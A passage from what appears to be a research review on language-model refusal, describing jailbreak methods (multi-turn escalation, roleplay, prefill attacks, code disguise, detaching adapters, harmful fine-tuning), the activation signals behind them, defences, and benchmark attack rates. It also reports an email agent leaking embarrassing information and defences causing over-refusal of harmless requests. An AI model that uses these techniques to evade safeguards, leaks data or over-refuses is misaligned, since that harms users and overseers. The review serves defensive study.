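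Sysformer failed on jailbreaks at first. Across 16 kinds of attack, models with Sysformer refused about as often as models with simpler defences. Sharma and colleagues then added examples of six attack types to the training data. In a test on 22 types not in the training data, average refusal rates ranged from 48% to 73% across four models, about the same as for the six types it had seen. What the module learned carried over to new types of attack, but many attacks still succeeded. Sharma and colleagues also warn that the design could create a new weakness, because the user's words influence the model's standing instructions.

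### Constitutional adapters

All these adapters learned from harmful requests, so they might fail on attacks that look different. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) found that adapters trained on jailbreaks and refusals generalised poorly to new jailbreaks, so they switched to training on documents that contain no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

The documents are based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from it, invented situations that test those principles, and wrote about 18,000 documents. Most are stories in which an AI character behaves well. About 2,000 are conversations in which an assistant advises someone facing a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal.

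Fine-tuning on such documents teaches a model their style as well as their values. To separate the two, Lowet and Kurzeja generated a control set of similar size and form from an invented handbook on careful work. It covers subjects such as gardening and home repair and leaves out ethics. They trained one LoRA on each set and subtracted:

ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K

C stands for the constitution and K for the control. The result, called a constitutional adapter, is another LoRA with twice the rank. In the paper's main model, Qwen3.5 4B, it has about 426,000 parameters, roughly one for every 11,000 in the model.

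Adapters trained on the base model, before post-training, worked on the finished chat model without further adjustment. Overall, they did about as well as adapters trained directly on the chat model. The adapters trained on the chat model did better against attacks spread over several turns, but they often made Qwen refuse programming tasks.

### Adapters with a gate

Lowet and Kurzeja built a second version that acts on activations instead of weights. It adds a steering vector v whose strength depends on the activation h:

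h ← h + α × ReLU(w·h + b) × v

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If w·h + b is 3, the model adds 3αv, and if it is −2, the model adds nothing. A rank-1 LoRA has no such cut-off, so a negative Ax moves the output in the opposite direction. This method learns the gate (w and b) and the vector v together, from the same documents as the LoRAs, whereas Lee and colleagues' CAST adds a fixed amount and needs labelled harmful prompts. For the control, the researchers run both sets of gated vectors and subtract their outputs instead of adding them.

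### Results against jailbreaks

The adapters had their clearest advantage against multi-turn attacks. One such attack, Crescendo, starts with an innocent topic and escalates gradually, backing up whenever the model refuses. Another, ActorAttack, approaches the goal through related people and subjects. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded, with results for the trained adapters averaged over three training runs.

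| Defence | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 95 |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | 96 | 90 |
| Plain refusal vector | 91 | 88 |
| LoRA, constitution only | 89 | 77 |
| Gated vectors, constitution only | 86 | 76 |
| LoRA, control subtracted | 75 | 59 |
| Gated vectors, control subtracted | 84 | 51 |

Adapters trained on the constitution alone reduced attack success by about 15 percentage points on average, and subtracting the control increased the reduction to about 30 points. These are large reductions for training data that contain no attacks, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time.

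Simpler attacks were easier to stop. With the control-subtracted LoRA, a fixed prompt that tells the model to reverse its refusals succeeded about 1% of the time, down from 56%. Safety instructions in the system prompt also helped against such attacks, but they helped less when the researchers put a long passage from a 1908 book about horses between the instructions and the attack. With enough padding, the instructions did worse than no instructions. The adapters, which act on every token, kept working despite the padding.

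The control adapters made the models easier to jailbreak with most single-turn attacks, so subtracting them might help simply by pushing the model towards refusing. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this by applying the control adapters in reverse, without the constitutional ones. This also weakened the defences, which counts against that explanation and supports their view that subtraction removes a shared effect of the documents' style.

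The training also carried over to a very different situation, in which the model acted as an email agent with a reason to leak embarrassing information. It leaked the information in 39% of trials without the control-subtracted LoRA and in about 3% with it.

### What the protection costs

The constitutional adapters increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points on average, about as much as the plain refusal vector did. The increase varied widely between training runs. For both LoRA and the gated vectors, the run with the best defence against multi-turn attacks also had the highest over-refusal. In that LoRA run, refusals of the harmless questions in XSTest rose by 35 points, compared with 7 and 16 points in the other two LoRA runs. Some of the extra protection probably came from refusing more requests in general.

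Programming performance fell more. The control-subtracted LoRA lowered the share of practical coding tasks that the model solved from 46% to 25%. The gated vectors lowered it to 38%, and the plain refusal vector only to 44%. On a test of calling software tools correctly, the model's score fell from 78% to about 64% with the LoRA and 65% with the gated vectors. General knowledge and school mathematics fell by only 2 to 5 points. The LoRA's loss of nearly half the model's coding performance would be a serious drawback for a company that wants its model to repair software but not to write exploits.

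A developer can limit over-refusal by adjusting α while the model runs. Lowet and Kurzeja found that raising α increased both protection and over-refusal, in a fairly smooth trade-off. A provider could use a low setting for most people and a higher one for sessions in which a monitor has detected repeated attempts at misuse.

The experiments are good evidence that a small adapter can govern skills in frozen weights well beyond the examples it was trained on. Training on documents about advice and good conduct changed how a model responded to disguised requests for harmful help. A few hundred thousand parameters can hardly hold a catalogue of harms, so the adapter probably relies on what the frozen model already represents. The evidence is limited to models of up to 8 billion parameters. The effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent in Llama, Gemma and Nemotron models, with one training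 run each, than in Qwen.

### Detaching the adapter

Anyone who can switch off a separate adapter can recover the original model exactly, including every skill the adapter constrained. Developers often merge a LoRA into the weights to avoid slowing the model down, but Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the LoRA update BA from the merged matrix gives back the original matrix W. Someone who has only the merged weights can't do this directly unless the original model is also public.

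A provider could keep one set of weights, attach the adapter for the general public and leave it off for vetted customers. Removing the adapter would also remove any loss of coding performance it caused. Lowet and Kurzeja designed their adapters for this setting, in which outsiders can only send prompts. They did not test attacks by someone with access to the adapter.

If a developer publishes the weights and the adapter as separate files, anyone who wants to misuse the model can leave out the adapter. Ordinary refusal training is harder to remove, because that requires retraining the model or interfering with its activations. Separate files would help the developer if the adapter contained the dangerous skill instead of the constraint.

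## Requests that reach the skill without triggering a refusal

Someone who can only send requests to a model can't detach its adapter or retrain its weights, but the skill is still there, so they only need to find a request that the model carries out instead of refusing. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations of why such requests exist. The first is mismatched generalization. Pretraining gives a model skills that work on many forms of input, and safety training covers far fewer, so the model may carry out a request in one form that it would refuse in another. The second is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse some requests, and a request can be written so that refusing conflicts with the other aims.

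In the toy model of refusal, mismatched generalization roughly means that the harm score g(x) stays low because the request looks unfamiliar. With competing objectives, the model can answer even when the score is high, because another objective outweighs the rule.

### Forms that safety training missed

Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, provide a clean test of mismatched generalization. Many can answer a question about an image in words or by marking a place in the image with a point or a box. Software that clicks buttons or moves a robot can act directly on the mark's coordinates. For *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests to compare the two kinds of output. The requests in each pair use the same image and question and differ only in the form of the reply.

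The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that five models refused.

| Type of harm | Reply in words | Reply as a point or box |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9 | 19.4 |
| Social stereotypes | 75.9 | 16.7 |
| Physical danger around robots | 43.8 | 12.7 |

Every model refused less often when asked to point, for all three types of harm. The true gap may be even larger, because the scoring counted it as a refusal when a model marked only clearly irrelevant objects, although the model might have failed to find the target.

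Models may comply with harmful pointing requests because a reply made of coordinates leaves no room for a refusal. Shayegani and colleagues tested this with a system prompt that told models to refuse harmful requests and gave them placeholder coordinates to use when refusing. For direct harm, the prompt raised Qwen3-VL 8B's refusals of pointing requests from 9.7% to 39.5%, but it also made the model refuse 43.7% of similar harmless questions, up from none. VisionReasoner 7B still refused fewer than 5% of harmful pointing requests. The format therefore explains at most part of the problem.

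Training was much more effective. Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on a small set of refusals, most of them refusals to point, mixed with harmless examples. The model then refused 96.5% of pointing requests involving direct harm, up from 9.7%. It also refused 68.9% of the robot requests, a type of harm that the training data didn't include, up from 4.9%. It still pointed at ordinary objects as well as before, but on a separate test of harmless requests it refused 24.7%, up from 15.3%.

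The best evidence that coverage was the problem comes from changing the training data. When Shayegani and colleagues kept the examples of refusing in words but removed the examples of refusing to point, the model refused more direct-harm questions (86.5%, up from 78.0%) but fewer pointing requests (1.8%, down from 9.7%). The training data still included ordinary pointing examples, which may have made the model more willing to point at anything. When they kept only the refusals to point, refusals rose to about 95% for both kinds of reply. The comparison is uneven because the first version had 20 refusals to learn from and the second had 100. But 20 were enough to improve refusals in words, so the small number doesn't fully explain why nothing carried over to pointing.

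A model can also fail to refuse a form of request even when it recognizes the harm. VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype requests, its reasoning favored refusal 64.5% of the time, yet it marked a target in more than 99% of cases. Shayegani and colleagues link this to earlier reports of language-model agents that make forbidden tool calls while refusing in words. Developers who give a model a new way to act can't assume that its existing refusals will cover it, so they have to test each form of output separately.

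### What jailbreaks do to the harm and refusal signals

If a model can recognise harm and still comply, its activations should show where refusal fails. *HARC* measures the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B during three kinds of successful jailbreak. The table shows the pattern in a late layer of Llama just before it begins its reply, and Qwen's pattern was similar.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
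|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request to seem acceptable | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona pattern fits competing objectives, since the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse. Disguising the request as code fits mismatched generalization, because the activations look much like those for a harmless request. Rewording is harder to explain, because the model answers even though the refusal signal is present. The strength of that signal at a single layer therefore isn't enough to predict whether a model will refuse.

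With personas and rewording, both signals returned during the first 32 tokens of the reply and were about as strong as for undisguised harmful requests. With code, they returned only moderately. *HARC* argues that the refusal signal returns too late, after the model has committed to complying. This is plausible, but the measurements only establish the order of events. Testing the cause requires changing the signal before the reply begins and checking whether the model then refuses.

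Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed harmful requests inside four roleplay framings and paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic. Across four models and two sets of requests, average refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without roleplay and from 0% to 10.4% with it.

To see what had changed, they subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. Call this difference r without roleplay and δ with it. They measured how much of the original difference remained as

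(δ · r) / (r · r)

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If r = (3, 4) and δ = (1, 0.5), the score is (3 + 2) / 25 = 0.2, so a fifth of the original difference is left in that direction.

In the late layers of three models, requests that got past refusal through roleplay scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the reply. Requests that the models still refused scored 0.26 to 0.30 at those later tokens. The models therefore still separated harmful from harmless requests while reading them, but much less of that difference was present just before the reply.

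For every model except Gemma 2 9B, the plain requests came with a short default system prompt and the roleplay requests didn't, so the missing prompt could explain some of the change. Gemma 2 9B had no system prompt in either case and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11.

Chowdhury and colleagues then changed the activations just before the reply. When they added the missing difference back, the models refused up to 100% of the unlocked requests. When they removed it from plain harmful requests, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. These figures are best cases, because the researchers chose the settings using the same requests on which they measured the effect. In a stricter test on held-out requests, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B with the values those heads produced without the roleplay scenario. Harmful compliance fell by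 56.2 percentage points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads didn't have this effect.

These results are good evidence that the model's state just before it replies affects whether it refuses, but they don't fully show how the request produces that state. Some of the edits were also imprecise. One that reversed the scenario's effect also raised refusals of the matched harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

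The refusal signal can also fade after the reply has begun. Some services let users write the opening of the model's reply, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do so. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes an opening that complies with the request, and the model continues it. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked the harm and refusal signals token by token through such openings. Both weakened, but the refusal signal did so faster. By the end of the opening, it had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests. The harm signal stayed above that level and was still detectable in the model's continuation.

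### Repairing the link between harm and refusal

If the harm signal often outlasts the refusal signal, a developer could train the model to produce the two together. The method in *HARC* does this with a LoRA adapter. Let p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations line up with the harm and refusal directions. For each harmful request, training reduces the loss

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

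where m is the level that both signals should reach. Suppose m = 0.3. A persona jailbreak with p_harm = 0.5 and p_ref = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.2, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, a similar loss discourages both signals. The method applies the same idea to the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the model recognises the harm only after it has started to answer.

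The table compares this coupling with ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful and harmless requests. Attack success is an average over four kinds of jailbreak, including one that disguises the request as code. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Attack success, average | Attack success, code disguise | Over-refusal, XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
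| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 | 64.7 |
| | Coupling | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 | 71.4 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 63.0 |
| | Coupling | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 | 71.7 |

Coupling stopped more attacks than ordinary fine-tuning and caused far less over-refusal. It was weakest against the code disguise, because it can only strengthen signals that are already present to some degree, and the disguised requests barely produced any. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, coupling brought the other three kinds of attack below a 1% success rate, but 24.2% of the code attacks still succeeded, down from 68.8%. *HARC* includes no tests against attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it.

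Yang and colleagues' defence restores the refusal signal while the model runs and needs no fine-tuning. It reads both signals just before the reply, when an attacker's opening hasn't yet had any effect, and sets a target:

target = ρ × max(refusal signal, harm signal)

The signals are in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests, and ρ sets the strength of the defence. If ρ = 3, the refusal signal is 1 and the harm signal is 2, the target is 6. Whenever the refusal signal drops too low, the defence pushes it back up towards the target. It does nothing if both signals are weak at the start. (The actual method applies this rule along several refusal directions.)

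In the three main test models, prefill attacks with a short fixed opening succeeded 54% to 89% of the time without the defence and at most 3.8% of the time with it. When the openings were 500 tokens long, the defence cut the success rate from 83–94% to at most 2.5%. With conditional steering by CAST and AlphaSteer, at least 64% of these longer attacks succeeded. In a fourth model, Qwen3 8B, 11.5% of the longer attacks still succeeded with the defence, on the one set of requests reported for all four models.

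The defence caused few additional refusals of harmless requests on XSTest. The refusal rate stayed at 7.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 12.0% to 16.0% in Gemma 4 E4B and from 6.0% to 6.4% in Qwen3.5 4B. To preserve skills, the defence had to skip requests that looked harmless. When Yang and colleagues applied it to every request, Qwen3.5's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%.

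A control test replaced the refusal directions with random ones to check whether the refusal directions mattered. Many attacks then succeeded in three of the four models. But in Gemma, random directions stopped nearly all of them, so its results provide little evidence that the defence worked by restoring refusal. The defence also depends on the model detecting that the original request is risky. An attacker who combined a disguised request with a forced opening might prevent the defence from activating, and someone running the weights could leave it out.

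### Training a model to answer disguised requests consistently

Consistency training relies on models usually refusing a harmful request when it is stated plainly. A developer pairs each plain request with a disguised version and trains the model to respond to both the same way. In the older form, the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of replies that it originally gave to the plain requests. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages memorisation. In their version, the model writes a new reply to the disguised request at each training step, and a frozen copy of the original model scores that reply as if it were a reply to the plain request.

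Each token in the reply receives a penalty:

log p(token, disguised request) − log q(token, plain request)

Here p is the token's probability under the model in training, and q is its probability under the frozen copy. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 after the disguised request, but the frozen copy gives it only 0.005 after the plain one, the penalty is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the reply instead begins with "Sorry", with p = 0.4 and q = 0.9, the penalty is about −0.8, so training favours that opening.

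Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 pairs. To test each model, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker, rewarding it whenever it obtained harmful help. The attackers succeeded about 97% of the time against the original models and about 1% or less against the trained ones. This test is harder than a fixed list of jailbreaks because the attacker can search for weaknesses in the particular defence.

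The older method held up less well in two Qwen models, where attacks succeeded on about 12% and 4% of the test requests. Han and colleagues give its average defence rate as 87%, which doesn't match these figures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The difference in side effects is clearer. In gpt-oss-20b, the older method stopped about as many attacks as the new version but reduced scores on science, mathematics and instruction-following to single digits, while the new version preserved much more of the model's ability. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of training methods left out training on a model's own fresh outputs, which these results suggest was a significant omission.

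Developers can also train a model to match its activations instead of its replies. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) applied this to five reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. A plain request and its disguised version may share no words, but both end with the same formatting tokens, usually about six, before the reply begins. The method minimises the squared distance between the two requests' activations at those tokens. For example, if the activations are (4, 5) for the plain request and (1, 3) for the disguised one, the squared distance is 3² + 2² = 13. After training, the model should start its reply in nearly the same state for both requests.

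Attackers trained against each model almost always succeeded on the original models, but after this training their success rate fell to near zero on three of the five. The older form of consistency training was much less reliable against these attackers in most of the models. General knowledge scores stayed within a few points of the originals. When Shah and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with arguments for answering a harmful request, the trained model often still refused, which suggests that the decision to refuse forms before the reasoning starts.

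The training seems to produce a refusal direction of its own. Shah and colleagues averaged the changes that training caused in Qwen3 8B's activations to get a vector. Adding this vector to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply. At moderate strengths, the vector caused almost no refusals of harmless requests, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them.

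Both kinds of consistency training depend on the model already refusing the plain request, and on the disguises in the training data being similar enough to those attackers will use. Shah and colleagues caution that neither method they compared gives complete security, and they did not test attackers who can compute gradients through the model's weights.

### A theorem about suppressed behaviour

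Better training can make successful jailbreaks rarer, but it may not be able to eliminate them. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any behaviour that training has only made less likely. They represent the model as a mixture of two text generators:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

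P₋ shows the unwanted behaviour, P₊ doesn't, and α is the share of the mixture that belongs to P₋. A prompt works as evidence about which generator is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds of P₋ after a prompt s are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

An attacker therefore wants a prompt that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊. Suppose that each well-chosen sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ against P₊ by e^β. After n sentences, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(βn), so if they start near α, they become even after about ln(1/α)/β sentences.

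For example, if α is one in a million and β is 0.5, the prompt needs 13.8/0.5, or about 28, sentences. If better training makes the behaviour a million times rarer, reducing α to one in a trillion, the prompt only doubles in length, to about 56 sentences. Wolf and colleagues also suggest that RLHF could make a model easier to attack by sharpening the contrast between good and bad behaviour, which would increase β.

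The result depends on three main assumptions. First, α must be greater than zero. Second, P₋ and P₊ must remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, so that each new sentence can add evidence. Third, P₋ must keep behaving badly whatever the prompt says. The third is especially demanding. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but it can do this without containing a component that would keep behaving badly after every possible prompt. If training taught every part of the model to refuse harmful requests, the theorem wouldn't apply.

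Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that a suitable prompt exists. It doesn't show how an attacker could find one or how difficult the search would be, and it doesn't cover outside classifiers that might block the prompt. It also concerns behaviour rather than ability, so it doesn't imply that a prompt could bring back a skill that a developer has removed. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that refusal training alone can ever be complete, but it doesn't measure how secure a particular model is.

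### Repeated tries

An attacker doesn't need a prompt that works every time. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but 1,000 tries bring it back to 63%. The attacker then needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success, which may be feasible if the attack is automated.

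Real tries are rarely independent. Suppose the success rate is 1% because one harmful request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who wants a particular answer then has a 1% chance of getting it, however often they repeat the request. But attackers learn from their failures, and a prompt that works once may keep working for other people. A provider can also notice repeated attempts and suspend the account. The formula shows why small error rates matter, but it can't convert a measured rate directly into an attacker's chance of success.

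### How robust leading models are

Recent tests show large differences between models. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (May 2026). Attacks that required little skill got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. A public jailbreak for the model's previous version still worked unchanged.

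*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's July estimates of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. Once somebody publishes an attack, it may become cheap for others to use, even if it was too expensive to find in July.

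Gray Swan regularly publishes results for new models. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse use both single messages and longer conversations. The table shows results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for three models it reported on in November 2026, as the percentage chance that one attempt succeeds. The last two columns are illustrations calculated with the formula for repeated tries, assuming 100 independent attempts at the same success rate.

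| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Chemical, 100 attempts | Biological, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 | 76 | 95 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 | 90 | 97 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models. In the competition held November 16 to 27, 2026, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 231 tries for a 50% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and about 6 for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

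These rates don't measure how often the same models refuse harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. The index gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without outside classifiers. A closed model's score can therefore reflect the whole product, including any filters around the model, while an open-weight model's score depends on the model's own refusals.

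## What later training does to the constraint

A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the conversation. Further training does change the weights, which can also change what the model refuses. Companies often train a model further for ordinary reasons, such as adapting it to medical or financial questions. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the examples and the provider runs the training.

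*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known demonstration that later training can weaken a model's refusals. Training on a small number of harmful examples weakened them severely, and training on common instruction data with no harmful content also weakened them to some extent.

### How much refusal is lost

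In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) measured how harmful and harmless training weaken refusals. After LoRA training on only ten harmful examples, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B complied with 67.5% to 75% of harmful requests, depending on the test set. After harmless training on school mathematics, medical questions or general instructions, Llama complied with 33% to 39.5%, roughly half as many. Before training, it complied with about 7%, according to a run that tracked the loss of refusals step by step.

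Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, studied a fine-tuning service whose customer submits only harmful examples. They trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 such examples and estimated how likely each model was to open its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. That probability ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before the training and from 0.03 to 0.07 after it. The models were already poorly constrained on requests for malicious code, with average compliance of 52% before the training. Afterwards it was 95%.

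In a separate comparison on one model, training on general harmful examples weakened refusals to write malicious code more than training on harmful examples about code did. A provider can't tell from the subject of a customer's data which refusals training on that data will weaken.

The harmful training also raised refusals of the harmless questions in XSTest from about 4% to 59%. The models seem to have become worse at refusing the right requests. If they had only become less inclined to refuse, this figure should have fallen.

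Estimates of the damage from harmless training vary widely. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the school mathematics problems that Asif and Amiri used. The model's share of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%, whereas Asif and Amiri report 34% to 39% after the same kind of training. The two groups used different test requests, judges and training settings, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. The length of training may also matter, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually got worse during the first two passes through the data and then partly recovered, for reasons they couldn't identify.

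The loss may also be hard to see on a standard test. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined five published models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Four of them still refused at least 99% of plain harmful requests. But the five models complied with 8% to 72% of harmful requests in their own fields, and an automated jailbreak succeeded against them 31% to 66% of the time. The main comparison doesn't include the original models, so some of this weakness may predate the fine-tuning.

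### Fewer refusals, but not always more harm

A model that stops refusing may still give no useful help. Two of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' training sets taught models to answer with a single letter or with yes or no. After training on the multiple-choice set, Qwen3 4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. A reply of "B" to a request for an exploit is useless, but Llama Guard 3, the automated judge, marked many such replies as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% in Qwen3 4B and from 7% to 36% in Qwen3 8B. Much of that increase probably reflects damage to the models' ability to write a reply.

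Even coherent compliance with a harmful request isn't always harmful. After training on general instructions, the models complied with such requests more often than they gave answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful. Results also depend on the choice of test, since after mathematics training Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of a model's replies alongside its safety score, because high perplexity is a sign of incoherent text.

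These experiments caught models writing nonsense, but they didn't test whether fluent exploits worked. Tian and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They counted garbled replies as failed attacks, and their models' average success on ordinary programming tasks fell only from 42% to 38% after harmful fine-tuning, so most of the models could still write working code. Mistral 7B was an exception. Its success rate fell from 7% to less than 1%, so its compliance was probably of little use to an attacker.

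### Why refusals are easy to lose

Jain and colleagues found that safety training changes the weights only slightly, which may explain why a little more training can undo it. If so, refusals should disappear quickly, while abilities from pretraining, including recognising harm, should mostly survive. The damage from training on ten examples fits the first prediction.

Tian and colleagues tested whether harm recognition survives harmful fine-tuning by training linear readouts to separate harmful from harmless requests. After the fine-tuning, three models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one test, yet readouts from their late layers still scored above 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The information was still there, though it could have moved without lowering the scores, because the researchers trained a new readout for each model. Across all five models, the harm direction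 had turned by an average of 54.4 degrees. A component that still read along the old direction would pick up only about 58% of a signal of the same strength (cos 54.4° ≈ 0.58). A model could therefore represent harm without passing that information to whatever triggers a refusal.

Training on mathematics can disturb a model's refusals, which a small change to the weights doesn't by itself explain. Asif and Amiri argue that training for a new task pushes activations along the directions that refusal depends on. In one run with Llama 3.1 8B, the fraction of the push that lay along four refusal directions rose from 0.12 to 0.46, as compliance with harmful requests rose from 7% to 41%. For a push in a random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations, the expected fraction would be about √(4/4096), or 0.03. Real activations don't use all dimensions equally, so 0.03 is probably too low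 a baseline, but the interference still seems to be more than random drift.

Another explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A model that has learned to say "I'm sorry" may have learned little about what to do later in a reply, so further training only has to change the opening. This fits the finding that the probability of opening with a refusal fell sharply.

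Harmful fine-tuning can break the usual connection between an opening refusal and the rest of the reply, so a model that still opens with a refusal isn't necessarily safe. Tian and colleagues found 32 requests for which a model, after one kind of harmful fine-tuning, had at least a 90% chance of opening with a refusal. For 22 of them, it began by refusing and then gave harmful content anyway.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, propose that refusals are fragile because they are unlike anything else the model writes. They collected replies to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests from two chat models. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of replies to harmless requests but more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Llama 3 8B began half of its replies to harmful requests with the same few words. On this view, safety training teaches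 a stock phrase that has little to do with the user's request and is easy to learn and overwrite.

To test this, the researchers trained models to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, with an unrelated fixed sentence, or with safe replies written for each request. The models learned both fixed texts within about 100 training steps. The researchers also measured the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly a batch of examples would change the weights. It was 59 for the fixed refusal, 54 for the unrelated sentence and only 7 for the request-specific replies. Learning to refuse with a stock phrase thus looked much like memorising an arbitrary sentence.

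The account also predicts that safe replies should last longer if the original model was more likely to produce them. Within each of three experimental set-ups, the correlation between perplexity, which is higher for less likely replies, and later loss of safety was 0.49 to 0.67. When Zhang and colleagues pooled the results, it was only 0.28, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation. Unusual wording is therefore at most part of the explanation, though the finding does agree with Labunets' evidence on varied openings.

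### Protecting refusals during training

If later training does its damage by moving activations along refusal directions, a provider can penalise that movement. RefusalGuard keeps the original weights frozen and learns small edits to the activations, adding this penalty to the training loss:

λ × ‖Pδ‖²

Here δ is the edit, P keeps only the part that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is one refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8). An edit of (1, 2) has a component of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 along it, so the penalty is 4.84λ. An edit of (4, −3) is larger, but its penalty is zero because it is at right angles to the refusal direction.

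With this protection, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B complied with only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests after training on the ten harmful examples. After harmless training, the models that Asif and Amiri tested complied with 3.5% to 7%. Protected models learned the new task slightly less well. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics was 79.3%, compared with 81.0% after ordinary LoRA training. The gap was larger in the experiment with harmful examples, where Llama scored 67% on the same subject instead of 76%.

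RefusalGuard also differs from LoRA by editing activations instead of weights, but the penalty seems to account for most of the difference in compliance. In Llama, compliance was 41% without the penalty and 12% with a moderate penalty, which lowered task performance by only about 1 percentage point.

Tian and colleagues' defence, SafeHold, protects the model's output. Before training starts, the provider chooses eight harmful requests and writes one standard refusal. At every training step, the provider adds two terms to the loss from the customer's data. The first penalises changes to the model's first-token probabilities when it replies to these requests. The second trains the model to produce the whole refusal.

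The second term matters because a model can learn to start a refusal without learning to finish it. If the model gives the first word a probability of 0.9, the loss on that word is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If it gives each later word a probability of 0.1, the loss on each is about 2.3. A defence that checks only the first word would not detect the high loss on the later ones.

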